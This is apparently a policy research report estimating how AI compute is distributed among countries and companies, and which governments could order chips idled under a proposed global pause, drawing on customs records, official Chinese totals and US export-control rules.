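Jiangsu province, on the east coast, had 284 data centers with 65.51 exaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). If the province counted 16-bit operations, that is about 66,000 H100e, less than Horinger has on one campus. That averages about 230 H100e per data center, though many presumably have no AI chips.

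*China's AI compute centers*, by the consultancy Sinolytics, reports that more than 30 Chinese cities are developing AI computing centers, but many sites in the west still mainly provide storage and ordinary computing. An analyst therefore can't assume that a new data center there contains AI chips. Counting buildings could easily mislead, as Horinger's northern zone shows.

Many of the chips in these centers are also hard to use together. *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a report from the government-linked research academy CAICT, attributes this to mixed hardware, slow networks and a mismatch between supply and demand. Across all types of computing facilities in China, 71.4 percent of racks were in use in June 2026. Low use makes a site harder to detect because idle chips give off little heat, but a pause would still have to cover the site.

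The Chinese government can see far more of the country's AI compute than outsiders can. By March 2026, it had connected 72 percent of that compute to a national monitoring and dispatch platform, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). More than 80 percent was in eight designated hubs, although these are whole regions rather than individual sites. If China joined a pause, its government could probably draw up a list of sites quickly, but other countries would still need a way to check it.

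### What the official totals mean

Unlike the United States, China publishes a national figure for "intelligent computing capacity". The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) put it at 788 EFLOPS (quintillion operations per second) in June 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), and at 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of that year, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026).

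CGTN describes the March 2026 total as a count of 16-bit operations. An H100 performs about 990 trillion of these per second, so if the earlier totals use the same format:

| Date | Official total | Simple conversion |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 EFLOPS | 0.8 million H100e |
| December 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.6 million H100e |
| March 2026 | 1,882 EFLOPS | 1.9 million H100e |
| June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | 2.2 million H100e |

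The December result is about a fifth below the chip count's estimate of 2.0 million H100e. The rough agreement is encouraging, but it could be a coincidence for several reasons.

One difficulty in interpreting China's official compute totals is the number format. China's earlier target for 2025 was 300 EFLOPS in 32-bit operations (Hanso, 2025), so it can't be compared directly with the newer totals. Nvidia also usually advertises speeds that assume its chips can skip zeros, which doubles the figure. If officials added up advertised speeds, a conversion based on their total overstates those chips' compute.

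It is also unclear which chips officials count. The total doubled in the second half of 2025, an increase of about 800,000 H100e. In all of 2025, Huawei produced only about 530,000 H100e and smugglers brought in perhaps 480,000. Some of the increase probably came from counting more facilities or installing chips bought earlier.

Official bodies also disagree. The head of the National Institute of Data Development gave a total of 2,400 EFLOPS for June 2026, 10 percent more than MIIT's figure, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). But CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that the National Data Administration published the same total as MIIT for the end of 2025.

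Hohhot, the city that includes Horinger, reports more than 125 EFLOPS of computing capacity, 96 percent of it for AI, according to Lian (2026). The AI share converts to about 121,000 H100e, while Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus had 41,000 running at the time. Other data centers in the city could account for the difference, or the city may have counted capacity that wasn't yet running.

None of this suggests that China has an enormous hidden reserve of compute. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the official total with China's entries in a ranking of scientific supercomputers. That ranking uses a much more demanding type of arithmetic, and China has stopped submitting its best machines. Changing the arithmetic alone reduces the official total from 1,882 EFLOPS to between 120 and 230.

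### Which Chinese companies hold the chips

Epoch AI doesn't divide its estimate for China among companies, so the best public evidence comes from individual sites:

| Company | Evidence | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Horinger and Wuhu | 134,000 H100e |
| ByteDance | Ulanqab, speculative | 123,000 H100e |
| Alibaba | Zhangbei | about 32,000 H100e |

These are minimums, and they don't show which company owns the most. Alibaba presumably also uses many of the 470,000 chips (about 70,000 H100e) that T-Head has sold, but the table may already include some of them.

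Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If the chips were 910Cs, they would equal about 38,000 H100e. TechNode (2026) reports that the AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950s in Inner Mongolia. These would provide about 80,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has now, but the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

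The evidence is weakest for Tencent and the state telecom companies. Pilz and colleagues could not locate Tencent's reported H100s, and official totals don't list the telecom companies' chips separately. A foreign government would need records from Chinese authorities or the companies that sold the chips to identify the owners of the other nine-tenths of China's compute.

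## Which countries hold the chips

Customs records can show which country received a chip even when nobody has found the building where it runs. Epoch AI uses them in its AI Chip Imports explorer, released on October 27, 2026. Epoch estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined.

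Applied to the roughly 39 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold by the end of September 2026, these shares give:

| Location | Share | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 28.1 million H100e |
| China | about 10% | 3.9 million H100e |
| All other countries | about 18% | 7.0 million H100e |

China's 3.9 million is more than the 2.75 to 3.1 million from a count by chip model for the same date, but the uncertainty about smuggling is large enough to explain the gap. The American figure is close to the five hyperscalers' 71 percent share of ownership by coincidence, since hyperscalers also have data centers abroad and many other companies keep chips in the United States.

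The United States and China together hold 82 percent of the world's AI compute, so cutting the total by 90 percent would require removing at least another 8 percentage points, or 3.1 million H100e, from other countries. That is 44 percent of the compute those countries hold.

### From customs records to national shares

Epoch AI combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. In outline, an estimate of this kind takes four steps:

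1. Choose the customs codes under which importers declare AI servers and chips.
2. Add up each country's imports under those codes and subtract what it exports again.
3. Divide by an average price to turn dollars into compute.
4. Add the chips that never cross a border, such as Huawei chips that stay in China.

A rough calculation for the United States shows how much depends on the price. Computer processing units worth $143.2 billion, a category that includes servers, entered the country in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. In the Supermicro smuggling case, $2.5 billion of hardware contained about 141,000 H100e. At that price:

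$143.2 billion ÷ $2.5 billion × 141,000 = about 8.1 million H100e

8.1 million ÷ 11.3 million H100e of projected world sales = 72 percent

The exact match with Epoch AI's figure is mostly luck, because the estimate depends on the assumed price per H100e. Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 averages about $21,500 per H100e, and at that price the same imports would amount to 6.7 million H100e, or only 59 percent of world sales. Neither price is accurate for Google's TPUs, which cost far less for the same compute.

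Analysts also can't identify AI servers by customs code alone. Nvidia declares its servers under code 8471.50 and its AI chips and graphics cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, and ordinary computers share these codes. The price per item helps, because a server with eight H100s costs about $250,000, but only if the records list individual items rather than just a monthly total.

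Using only the codes for bare chips would be worse. According to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work*, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips of all kinds, but its own production and reported chip imports ($40 billion in 2023) account for only half of that. Much of the rest presumably arrives inside finished products such as servers and phones.

Factories in third countries add a further complication. Mexico and Taiwan account for about half of all US trade in AI-related products, according to *Trade in AI-Related Products*, and Mexico matters for both imports and exports. Suppose an American company imports $1 million of chips from Taiwan, sends them to a factory in Mexico and gets them back inside servers worth $1.5 million:

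imports: $1 million + $1.5 million = $2.5 million

imports minus exports: $2.5 million − $1 million = $1.5 million

Subtracting exports gives the right answer for the United States. This is harder for Mexico, because chips enter the country under one code and leave under another. An analyst who tracked only the first code would wrongly conclude that the chips had stayed in Mexico and overstate the rest of the world's share.

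American tariffs have so far given importers little reason to mislabel AI servers. The 25 percent duty that took effect in January 2026 covers a narrow range of advanced chips and exempts anything imported for use in US data centers. Hsiao reports that this exemption is now under discussion. If it were removed, some importers might choose codes or routes that avoid the duty, which would make the records less reliable.

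### Chips that move on

Hardware can also leave a country without a correct declaration. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers that had arrived from one Asian country falsely declared as electric components and were about to be shipped to another. At the price in the Supermicro case, that shipment contained only about 700 H100e.

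The total diverted through Malaysia is probably far larger. Epoch AI found a mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade records that could represent about 180,000 H100e, or almost 1 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Estimates based on Malaysia's records, but not those based on China's, would put this compute in the wrong country.

Hong Kong raises a similar problem on a larger scale. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage there in November 2026, waiting for Beijing to allow them into mainland China. At one H100e each, these chips equal about 1.5 percent of the compute sold worldwide by the end of September. International trade data treat Hong Kong and China as separate customs territories. An analyst who follows that convention would count the chips as outside China, although a single decision by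 Beijing could let them in.

Both errors would make China's share too low and the rest of the world's too high. They affect how many governments have to take part, but not the combined total for all countries. If 2 percentage points counted elsewhere belong to China, the United States and China together hold 84 percent, and the shortfall shrinks from 8 points to 6.

### Other counts of the same chips

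Epoch AI also has an older estimate that doesn't use trade data. In May 2025, its database of GPU clusters placed about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, a set of charts made from the same database, uses 482 existing clusters with known locations and gets somewhat different shares:

| Method | United States | China | All other countries |
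|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and production data, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| 482 clusters from the same database | 77.6% | 10.8% | 11.6% |

All three estimates put the American share between 72 and 78 percent. They differ more on the rest of the world, which matters for a pause. According to the May 2025 figures, the United States and China together hold about 90 percent, so they could make a 90 percent cut without any other country if both switched off everything.

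The cluster data probably understate the rest of the world's share of compute, because large clusters get more publicity than a few racks at a bank in Brazil or a small cloud company in Singapore. Customs data include those racks but can also count chips in countries they only passed through, so the true share is more likely to be a little below 18 percent than above it.

The Chinese figure is also sensitive to the dates and clusters chosen. The two rows based on clusters draw on the same database, yet China's share differs by about 4 points between them, before any adjustment for clusters that Chinese companies don't disclose.

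Epoch AI's catalogue of large sites also shows the United States far ahead. Of its 99 sites, 15 are in Texas, 7 each are in Ohio and Virginia, and 4 each are in Nebraska and Iowa, for a total of 37 in five states. But the catalogue can't provide national shares, because American permits are public and that makes American sites easier for Epoch AI to find.

Combining the catalogue with the customs estimate does reveal something about the missing sites. The catalogue covers about 46 percent of the world's running compute. Even if every listed site were American, the United States would still have a large amount of compute elsewhere:

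72 − 46 = 26 percent of the world's compute

If both estimates are right, more than a third of American compute must therefore be in buildings the catalogue doesn't list. Outsiders can be fairly confident which country the chips are in without knowing which buildings hold them.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, also places almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters in the United States, but it takes that number from Epoch AI's cluster study and so adds no independent support. The study's own model calculates how profitable a new data center would be in different countries, which helps in guessing where chips will go next but doesn't count the ones already installed.

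Researchers at the University of Oxford have taken another approach and recorded which countries have cloud regions that offer AI chips. Their list shows where customers can rent chips but not how many chips each region has, so we can't use it to work out how the 18 percent is divided.

### The countries after China

Few countries publish how much AI compute they have, and announced projects are much easier to find than running ones. The ranking of countries below China is therefore uncertain.

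Europe has the best regional estimate. Europe 2031 puts its share of the world's compute at roughly 5 percent, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025, with most of it in the Nordic countries. Its database of AI data centers of at least 10 megawatts suggests about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At the average for the sites in Epoch AI's catalogue, that would be:

2,000 megawatts × 1,050 H100e = 2.1 million H100e, or about 6 percent of the 36 million running worldwide

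Findings by Phillips-Robins and colleagues imply a much lower share. They found in June that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together appeared to have less compute than Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. That campus had 818,000 H100e in November and presumably no more in June, so the European sites had at most about 3 percent of the 25 million H100e then running. Both estimates can be right, because the lower one leaves out smaller sites and those that opened after June. A range of 3 to 6 percent for all of Europe seems reasonable.

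Europe's few well-documented machines outside the Nordic countries are small on a world scale. Germany's JUPITER and Deutsche Telekom's cloud in Munich have about 49,000 H100e between them, and Mistral's Bruno in France has 35,000. In each country, these machines make up about 0.1 percent of the world's stock. The national totals must be higher, since cloud companies also run chips there.

Malaysia probably has the most AI compute in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI lists two sites there, DayOne Nusajaya and DayOne Kempas, both in the state of Johor. The cloud company Megaspeed is the region's largest reported importer of Nvidia hardware. It bought $4.6 billion of it between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. Nvidia found about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. If these were the same mix of models as the missing chips, they equal about 190,000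 H100e, or 1 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Some may be in neighboring countries and some may be in the DayOne buildings, so adding Megaspeed's total to DayOne's could overstate Malaysia's compute.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* cites an older forecast that Malaysia would become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026. The forecast also covered ordinary data centers, so it is only weak evidence about AI chips. Chinese companies rent some of Malaysia's AI compute, so Malaysia matters for a pause even though those users are elsewhere.

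Most of the evidence for the Gulf states and India concerns planned data centers. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* listed Johor, India, Brazil and the Middle East as places where export rules might affect giant AI clusters, but it put most existing and future capacity in the United States and its close partners. Saudi Arabia's largest project, HUMAIN, was not running in July 2026. Emirati companies' chips aren't necessarily in the Emirates, since one such company, Core42, leases two buildings at Lake Mariner in New York State.

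The table below combines this evidence with the capacity that Europe 2031 lists or forecasts. The European figures are forecasts for all sites by 2031, while those for other countries are totals of individual announcements of a gigawatt or more.

| Country | Evidence of running compute | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | two sites in Johor; perhaps 190,000 H100e at Megaspeed in the region | several hundred megawatts |
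| Norway | part of the Nordic group, which has most of Europe's compute | 1.9 GW |
| Germany | 49,000 H100e in two systems | 1.9 GW |
| France | 35,000 H100e in one system | 7.8 GW |
| Japan | marginal in the 2025 cluster data | several hundred megawatts |
| South Korea | no major site known in June 2026 | 4 GW |
| Saudi Arabia | largest project not running in July 2026 | 3.5 GW |
| United Arab Emirates | mostly announcements | 5 GW |
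| India | mostly announcements | 5 GW |
| Canada | mostly announcements | 3.6 GW |
| Brazil | mostly announcements | 2.5 GW |

Malaysia and one of the Nordic countries are the most likely candidates for third place. The United Kingdom, home of the Isambard-AI supercomputer, probably ranks near Germany and France, and Europe 2031 projects that the country will have a site of more than 500 megawatts by 2031. In June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues could identify no major operating concentration of AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Ranking countries by announcements would give a very different list, led by France, the Emirates and India.

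### How many more countries a 90 percent cut needs

Europe alone would not supply the missing 8 points, even if every European country took part. If Europe has 3 to 6 percent of the world's compute, another 2 to 5 points would have to come from Asia, the Gulf or the rest of the Americas.

The number of governments depends on how unevenly the 18 percent is spread. Suppose 30 countries share it, with the second-largest holding half as much as the largest, the third a third as much, and so on. The largest would have 4.5 percent of the world's compute, the next 2.3 and the next 1.5:

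4.5 + 2.3 + 1.5 = 8.3 percent

Three countries would then be enough. If 20 countries had equal shares, each would have 0.9 percent and nine would have to join. The uneven pattern is more realistic, because a few big campuses can largely determine a country's total. But the European and Malaysian evidence doesn't suggest that any country has as much as 4.5 percent, so five or six seems a better guess than three.

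An error in the American share changes this number quickly. With China held at 10 percent:

| US share | Points still needed | Share of the rest of the world's compute | Countries, uneven pattern | Countries, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 14 | 58% | 6 | 12 |
| 69% | 11 | 52% | 5 | 11 |
| 72% | 8 | 44% | 3 | 9 |
| 75% | 5 | 33% | 2 | 7 |
| 78% | 2 | 17% | 1 | 4 |

An estimate that relies on prices, shared customs codes and trade through Mexico could easily be wrong by 3 percentage points in either direction. Exemptions have a similar effect. If participating governments let hospitals, armed forces and other essential users keep 3 percent of the world's compute, they need 11 points from the rest of the world instead of 8. Reaching 11 points would take six countries under the uneven pattern and 13 if the shares are equal.

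Both patterns are based on the assumption that each government can switch off all the chips in its territory. American companies own many of those chips, and the US government might be able to order them to switch some off without the host country's help.

### New sites in the Gulf and Southeast Asia

If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 98 million H100e by September 2027. Suppose that by then HUMAIN has installed all 600,000 of its planned chips, the Emirates have opened 1 gigawatt of their planned 5, and Malaysia has added 500 megawatts, all with Blackwell chips:

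1.5 million + 1.2 million + 0.6 million = 3.3 million H100e, or 3.4 percent of the world's stock

If all of these chips would otherwise have gone to the United States, the American share would fall from 72 percent to just under 69 percent, and the share needed from other countries would rise from 8 percentage points to about 11. The Gulf states would also be harder to leave out, since Saudi Arabia alone would have at least 1.5 percent of the world's compute.

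This schedule is optimistic. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, following the war in Iran, could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. In the Carnegie model, the Emirates and the United States are the most attractive places to build, mainly because projects there get power sooner. An 18-month delay caused by war would drop the Emirates to fourth.

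Delays in the United States could matter more, because it receives most of the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its value. With that delay, the United States would fall to fifth in their ranking, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. State moratoriums on data centers could cause such delays.

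Suppose that only 60 percent of the chips sold in the year to September 2027 go to the United States, instead of 72 percent:

28.1 million + 0.60 × 58.5 million = 63.2 million H100e

63.2 million ÷ 97.5 million = 65 percent

If China stayed at 10 percent, the other countries would have to supply 15 percentage points. A moratorium meant to slow AI could therefore make a later worldwide pause harder to organize by moving chips into countries that would each have to agree to the pause.

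The large projects announced outside the United States, China and Europe look smaller when compared with the capacity forecast for 2031. The six countries with projects of a gigawatt or more have announced almost 24 gigawatts. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts worldwide by 2031, so those projects would be about 6 percent of the total even if companies built all of them. It also forecasts that the United States will have a little under 70 percent of the world's capacity and China 15 percent, measured in power. The share other countries would have to supply would shrink to about 6 percentage points, although China's share would be smaller if measured in H100e.

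## Location or company nationality as the basis for authority

A government can order chips idle because they are on its territory or because one of its companies owns them. These conditions cover different chips, since American companies own many AI chips outside the United States and foreign companies keep some of theirs inside it. The United States also has some influence over the supply of chips that meet neither condition, though it can't necessarily switch them off. American firms designed about 95 percent of the world's AI compute, and American export law restricts who may receive those chips, even when one foreign company transfers them to another.

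### Who can do what at four sites

The table shows which government has the strongest hold on four data centers, each with a different combination of owner and location.

| Site and chip owner | Cut the power | Enter the building | Punish the owner's executives | Withhold parts and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | United States | United States | United States | United States |
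| Dublin, Ireland (Microsoft) | Ireland | Ireland | United States | United States |
| Lake Mariner, New York (Core42) | United States | United States | United Arab Emirates | United States |
| Munich, Germany (Deutsche Telekom) | Germany | Germany | Germany | United States |

At New Carlisle, American authorities could order the utility to cut the power, send inspectors with a warrant and prosecute Amazon's executives if they refused to cooperate. The authorities would still need a legal basis for the shutdown. Existing emergency powers weren't written for shutting down AI chips, and Amazon could challenge their use in court.

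Microsoft's data centers in Dublin are on Irish soil, so only Ireland can send police to them or disconnect them from the grid. The American government can order Microsoft's headquarters to shut the servers down remotely, and it can punish executives there who refuse. Ireland could respond by forbidding Microsoft's local staff to help.

The United States could shut down Core42's two buildings at Lake Mariner even though Core42 is an Emirati company and most of its executives are probably beyond the reach of American prosecutors. Core42 leases the buildings, and the landlord and the utility, which both have to obey American law, can each cut the power.

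The United States has the least influence in Munich, where Deutsche Telekom runs about 10,000 Nvidia chips. The US government could stop Nvidia from sending replacement parts and software updates, but the chips would keep running on the software they already have. If 10 percent of them failed each year and Deutsche Telekom could replace none, 90 percent would still work after a year, so an embargo on parts would be much too slow for an emergency pause.

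### Orders that follow a company abroad

The closest American precedent for an ownership-based order concerns data. In 2013, prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the law behind the warrant did not cover data stored abroad. Congress changed the law in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires service providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they keep it.

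The dispute lasted more than four years because the older law did not clearly apply outside the country. In an emergency, a government that wanted American companies to idle their foreign chips within days would therefore need a law already in place that explicitly covers those chips.

The CLOUD Act also addresses conflicts between countries' laws. A provider can ask a court to cancel a demand if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and compliance could break the law of a country that has a data agreement with the United States. A shutdown law would probably need a similar procedure, but months of hearings would defeat the purpose of an emergency order.

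A shutdown would also give host countries more reason to object than a demand for data does. Microsoft's Irish customers can keep using their accounts when it copies emails for a prosecutor, but they would lose a service if it shut down its chips in Dublin.

The European Union can put pressure on foreign companies through its market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make developers of general-purpose AI models restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, and to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. This applies to American developers even if they have no chips in Europe. But a company that withdrew its model from the EU could keep training the next one in Texas, so the EU has much more power over sales than over compute.

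### What export licenses can do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports of AI chips need a license. Until recently, its rules covered the chips but not the computing done on them. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips they weren't allowed to buy.

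BIS narrowed this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world needs a license if they know the data center will provide a "significant volume" of compute to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China.

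The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, that is:

990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 = about 760 H100e

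That is just over four racks of Blackwell chips, or less than a megawatt. Splitting the work among several buildings doesn't avoid the limit, because BIS adds up the compute at data centers that are linked to work as one. So American export officials have already adopted a size limit close to the 1-megawatt threshold that would suit a register for a 90 percent cut.

The rule also covers changes in use. If a data center bought its chips for European customers and later starts to serve Alibaba, the owner or operator needs a license. Recommender systems of retailers and social media companies are exempt.

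Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This penalty shows the limits of the approach, because BIS can refuse to let them buy more chips, but they can keep running the chips they already have.

Losing access to new chips is a serious threat to a data center company while the world's compute is growing 2.5-fold a year. The threat would be much weaker during a pause in which governments stopped chip deliveries to everyone, because a company that ignored a shutdown order couldn't have bought more chips anyway, at least until the pause ended.

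BIS has previously been reluctant to interrupt chips that are already running. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, but it did not require legitimate data center operators to stop their operations. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the guidance also did not cut off servicing for the machines.

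The November rule could also face legal challenges. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects contestable. Congress could give BIS a firmer legal basis by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud access. The House had passed it by July, according to *Weekly* (2026), a chip industry newsletter.

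### License conditions for the Gulf and China

A license can oblige a buyer to accept conditions that its own government hasn't imposed. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42, Core42's parent company, and HUMAIN of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, if they met security and reporting requirements. Together that is:

70,000 × 2.5 = 175,000 H100e, or about 0.4 percent of the world's stock in September 2026

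HUMAIN plans to install up to 600,000 chips, so it needs many more approvals from the American government and has a strong reason to keep it satisfied. The government will have less influence once most of the chips have arrived.

BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) comes closer to what a pause would require. It lets approved foreign data centers receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, the data centers have to accept visits by American officials and report on how they use the hardware. This gives the United States a way to check foreign sites it could not otherwise enter, although the host government can still turn the inspectors away.

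Licenses can include detailed terms even for China. A January 2026 rule from BIS (2026) allows sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 if an independent laboratory in the United States tests them and the buyer has adequate security procedures. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and the buyer must screen remote users.

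BIS could add a duty to idle the chips on request. If it had started with all exports today, and the stock abroad grew 2.5-fold over the next year, the clause would then cover 60 percent of the chips outside the United States:

(2.5 − 1) ÷ 2.5 = 0.60

This would resemble Buterin's plan to put a lock in every new machine, but with a contract instead of a lock. The United States would still depend on the buyer to obey the clause or on the host country to enforce it.

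### Chinese companies on rented chips in Southeast Asia

The Irish Times reported in *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained some of their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers to get access to Nvidia's chips. One of these data centers, in Johor, Malaysia, belongs to the Malaysian company YTL. According to Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026), the New York Times found that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips there for Alibaba. Speedmatrix is a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating over missing chips.

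Each fact about the Johor site points to a different government:

| Basis for authority | Company involved | Government | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | YTL | Malaysia | the power supply |
| Ownership | Megaspeed, through Speedmatrix | Singapore | the chips, through the parent company |
| User | Alibaba | China | Alibaba's own jobs |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | new chips, parts and software |

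China could order Alibaba to stop its work, but Speedmatrix could then rent the chips to someone else. Singapore could order Megaspeed's managers to shut the chips down, though it would be relying on a company that may have hidden hardware before. Malaysia is the only one of the four that can cut the power without any of these companies' help.

In November, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of organizations that exporters may not supply without a license. Malaysia's investment agency then prepared to advise every data center operator in the country not to host the seven companies, lease space to them or provide them with services. If operators follow that advice, Speedmatrix will lose the building that houses its chips, which the American blacklisting could not have achieved by itself.

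Alibaba could have used the same kind of chips in the same region, but owned by an American company. SemiAnalysis has described a large cluster in Southeast Asia that Oracle runs for ByteDance. The United States can give Oracle a direct order, so US authority over two clusters with Chinese users can differ greatly depending on who owns the chips.

Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is close to what American cloud companies had left after serving the leading American AI developers, so it is a maximum rather than a likely value. The cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese companies and, as far as the post's author knows, don't tell the US government either.

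A better guess comes from ChinaTalk, which checked its supply-based total of 2.8 million H100e, rented chips included, by working out how much compute China's AI industry would need for its known activities. The second estimate came out nearly the same. The two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished, although the second admits to a good deal of guesswork. Subtracting the 2.0 million H100e that were probably in China at the end of 2025 gives:

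2.8 million − 2.0 million = 0.8 million H100e rented abroad

That was about 4 percent of the world's compute, and it has probably grown since. In Malaysia alone, ByteDance arranged a $2.5 billion chip deal through a foreign cloud partner, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. At the 2025 average price of about $21,500 each, that would buy roughly 116,000 H100e.

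Users are also harder to identify than owners or buildings. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents, according to *Weekly*. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities before a government could base a shutdown on who was using the chips.

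The November rule may push some compute out of American reach. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026). A Huawei chip in Inner Mongolia is located in China, has a Chinese owner and needs no American license. The shift can't be very fast, though, because Huawei is expected to produce only about 870,000 H100e in 2026.

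### How much compute the United States reaches

About 72 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States. American companies own somewhat more. At the end of September 2026, the five hyperscalers, SpaceX and CoreWeave had roughly:

26.7 + 1.75 + 1.76 = 30.2 million H100e, or 77 percent of 39 million

Other American owners, such as Tesla and the smaller neoclouds, probably bring the share to about 80 percent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives the same share for large American cloud companies at the end of 2025, but it uses the same Epoch AI data.

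These two shares overlap heavily, but nobody has published the size of the overlap. Epoch AI does not break down its ownership figures by country, and notes that American hyperscalers fairly often build abroad. The missing number is the amount of foreign-owned compute in the United States. Core42's buildings show that it isn't zero. If it is 2 percent of the world's total, which is a guess, the rest follows by subtraction:

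| | In the United States | Abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American owner | 70% | 10% | 80% |
| Foreign owner | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| Total | 72% | 28% | 100% |

The United States would then reach 28.1 million H100e by location alone and 31.2 million by company nationality alone. Using both, it would reach 32 million H100e, or 82 percent of the world's compute.

The United States is the only government with a strong claim to authority over 70 percent of the world's compute. Conflicts can arise over another 12 percent, or 4.7 million H100e. Most of this is American-owned hardware abroad, which a host country could try to keep running. Foreign-owned hardware in the United States, 2 percent of the world's compute, is a smaller problem because the foreign government could object to a shutdown but couldn't restore the power.

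An error in the estimate that 72 percent of the world's compute is in the United States would hardly affect the combined figure. If only 69 percent is there, 3 more points of American-owned hardware must be abroad, and the American government can still order its owners to idle it. The combined figure depends on how much American companies own. It falls to 79 percent if they own 77 percent of the world's compute, and rises to 85 percent if they own 83 percent.

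The 82 percent depends on host countries letting American companies comply. If they all refused and kept the chips running, the United States would be able to reach only the 72 percent on American soil.

Of the 18 percent that is abroad and foreign-owned, about 10 points are in China and 8 are elsewhere. Roughly 4 of China's 10 points are Chinese-designed chips, which American export law doesn't cover. The law covers the other 14 points, but the United States can't enforce it on the roughly 6 that are Nvidia and AMD chips already in China. Export licenses are therefore useful mainly for the 8 points in other countries, where the United States can use them to persuade owners and host governments to take part.

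### The case for each approach

Ownership is much faster. Orders to seven companies would cover 77 percent of the world's compute. To cover a similar amount by location, the American government would need to know about hundreds of buildings. The mixture of site sizes assumed earlier implies about 870 sites of 10 megawatts or more worldwide. If 72 percent of them are American:

870 × 0.72 = about 630 sites

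Authority based on location works better for verifying that the chips are off. Inspectors can enter the building and the utility can measure its electricity use, even when they don't know who owns the chips, as with foreign tenants of a shared hall. The two approaches can be used together, so it probably makes sense to send instructions to the owners on the first day and inspectors to the largest sites soon after.

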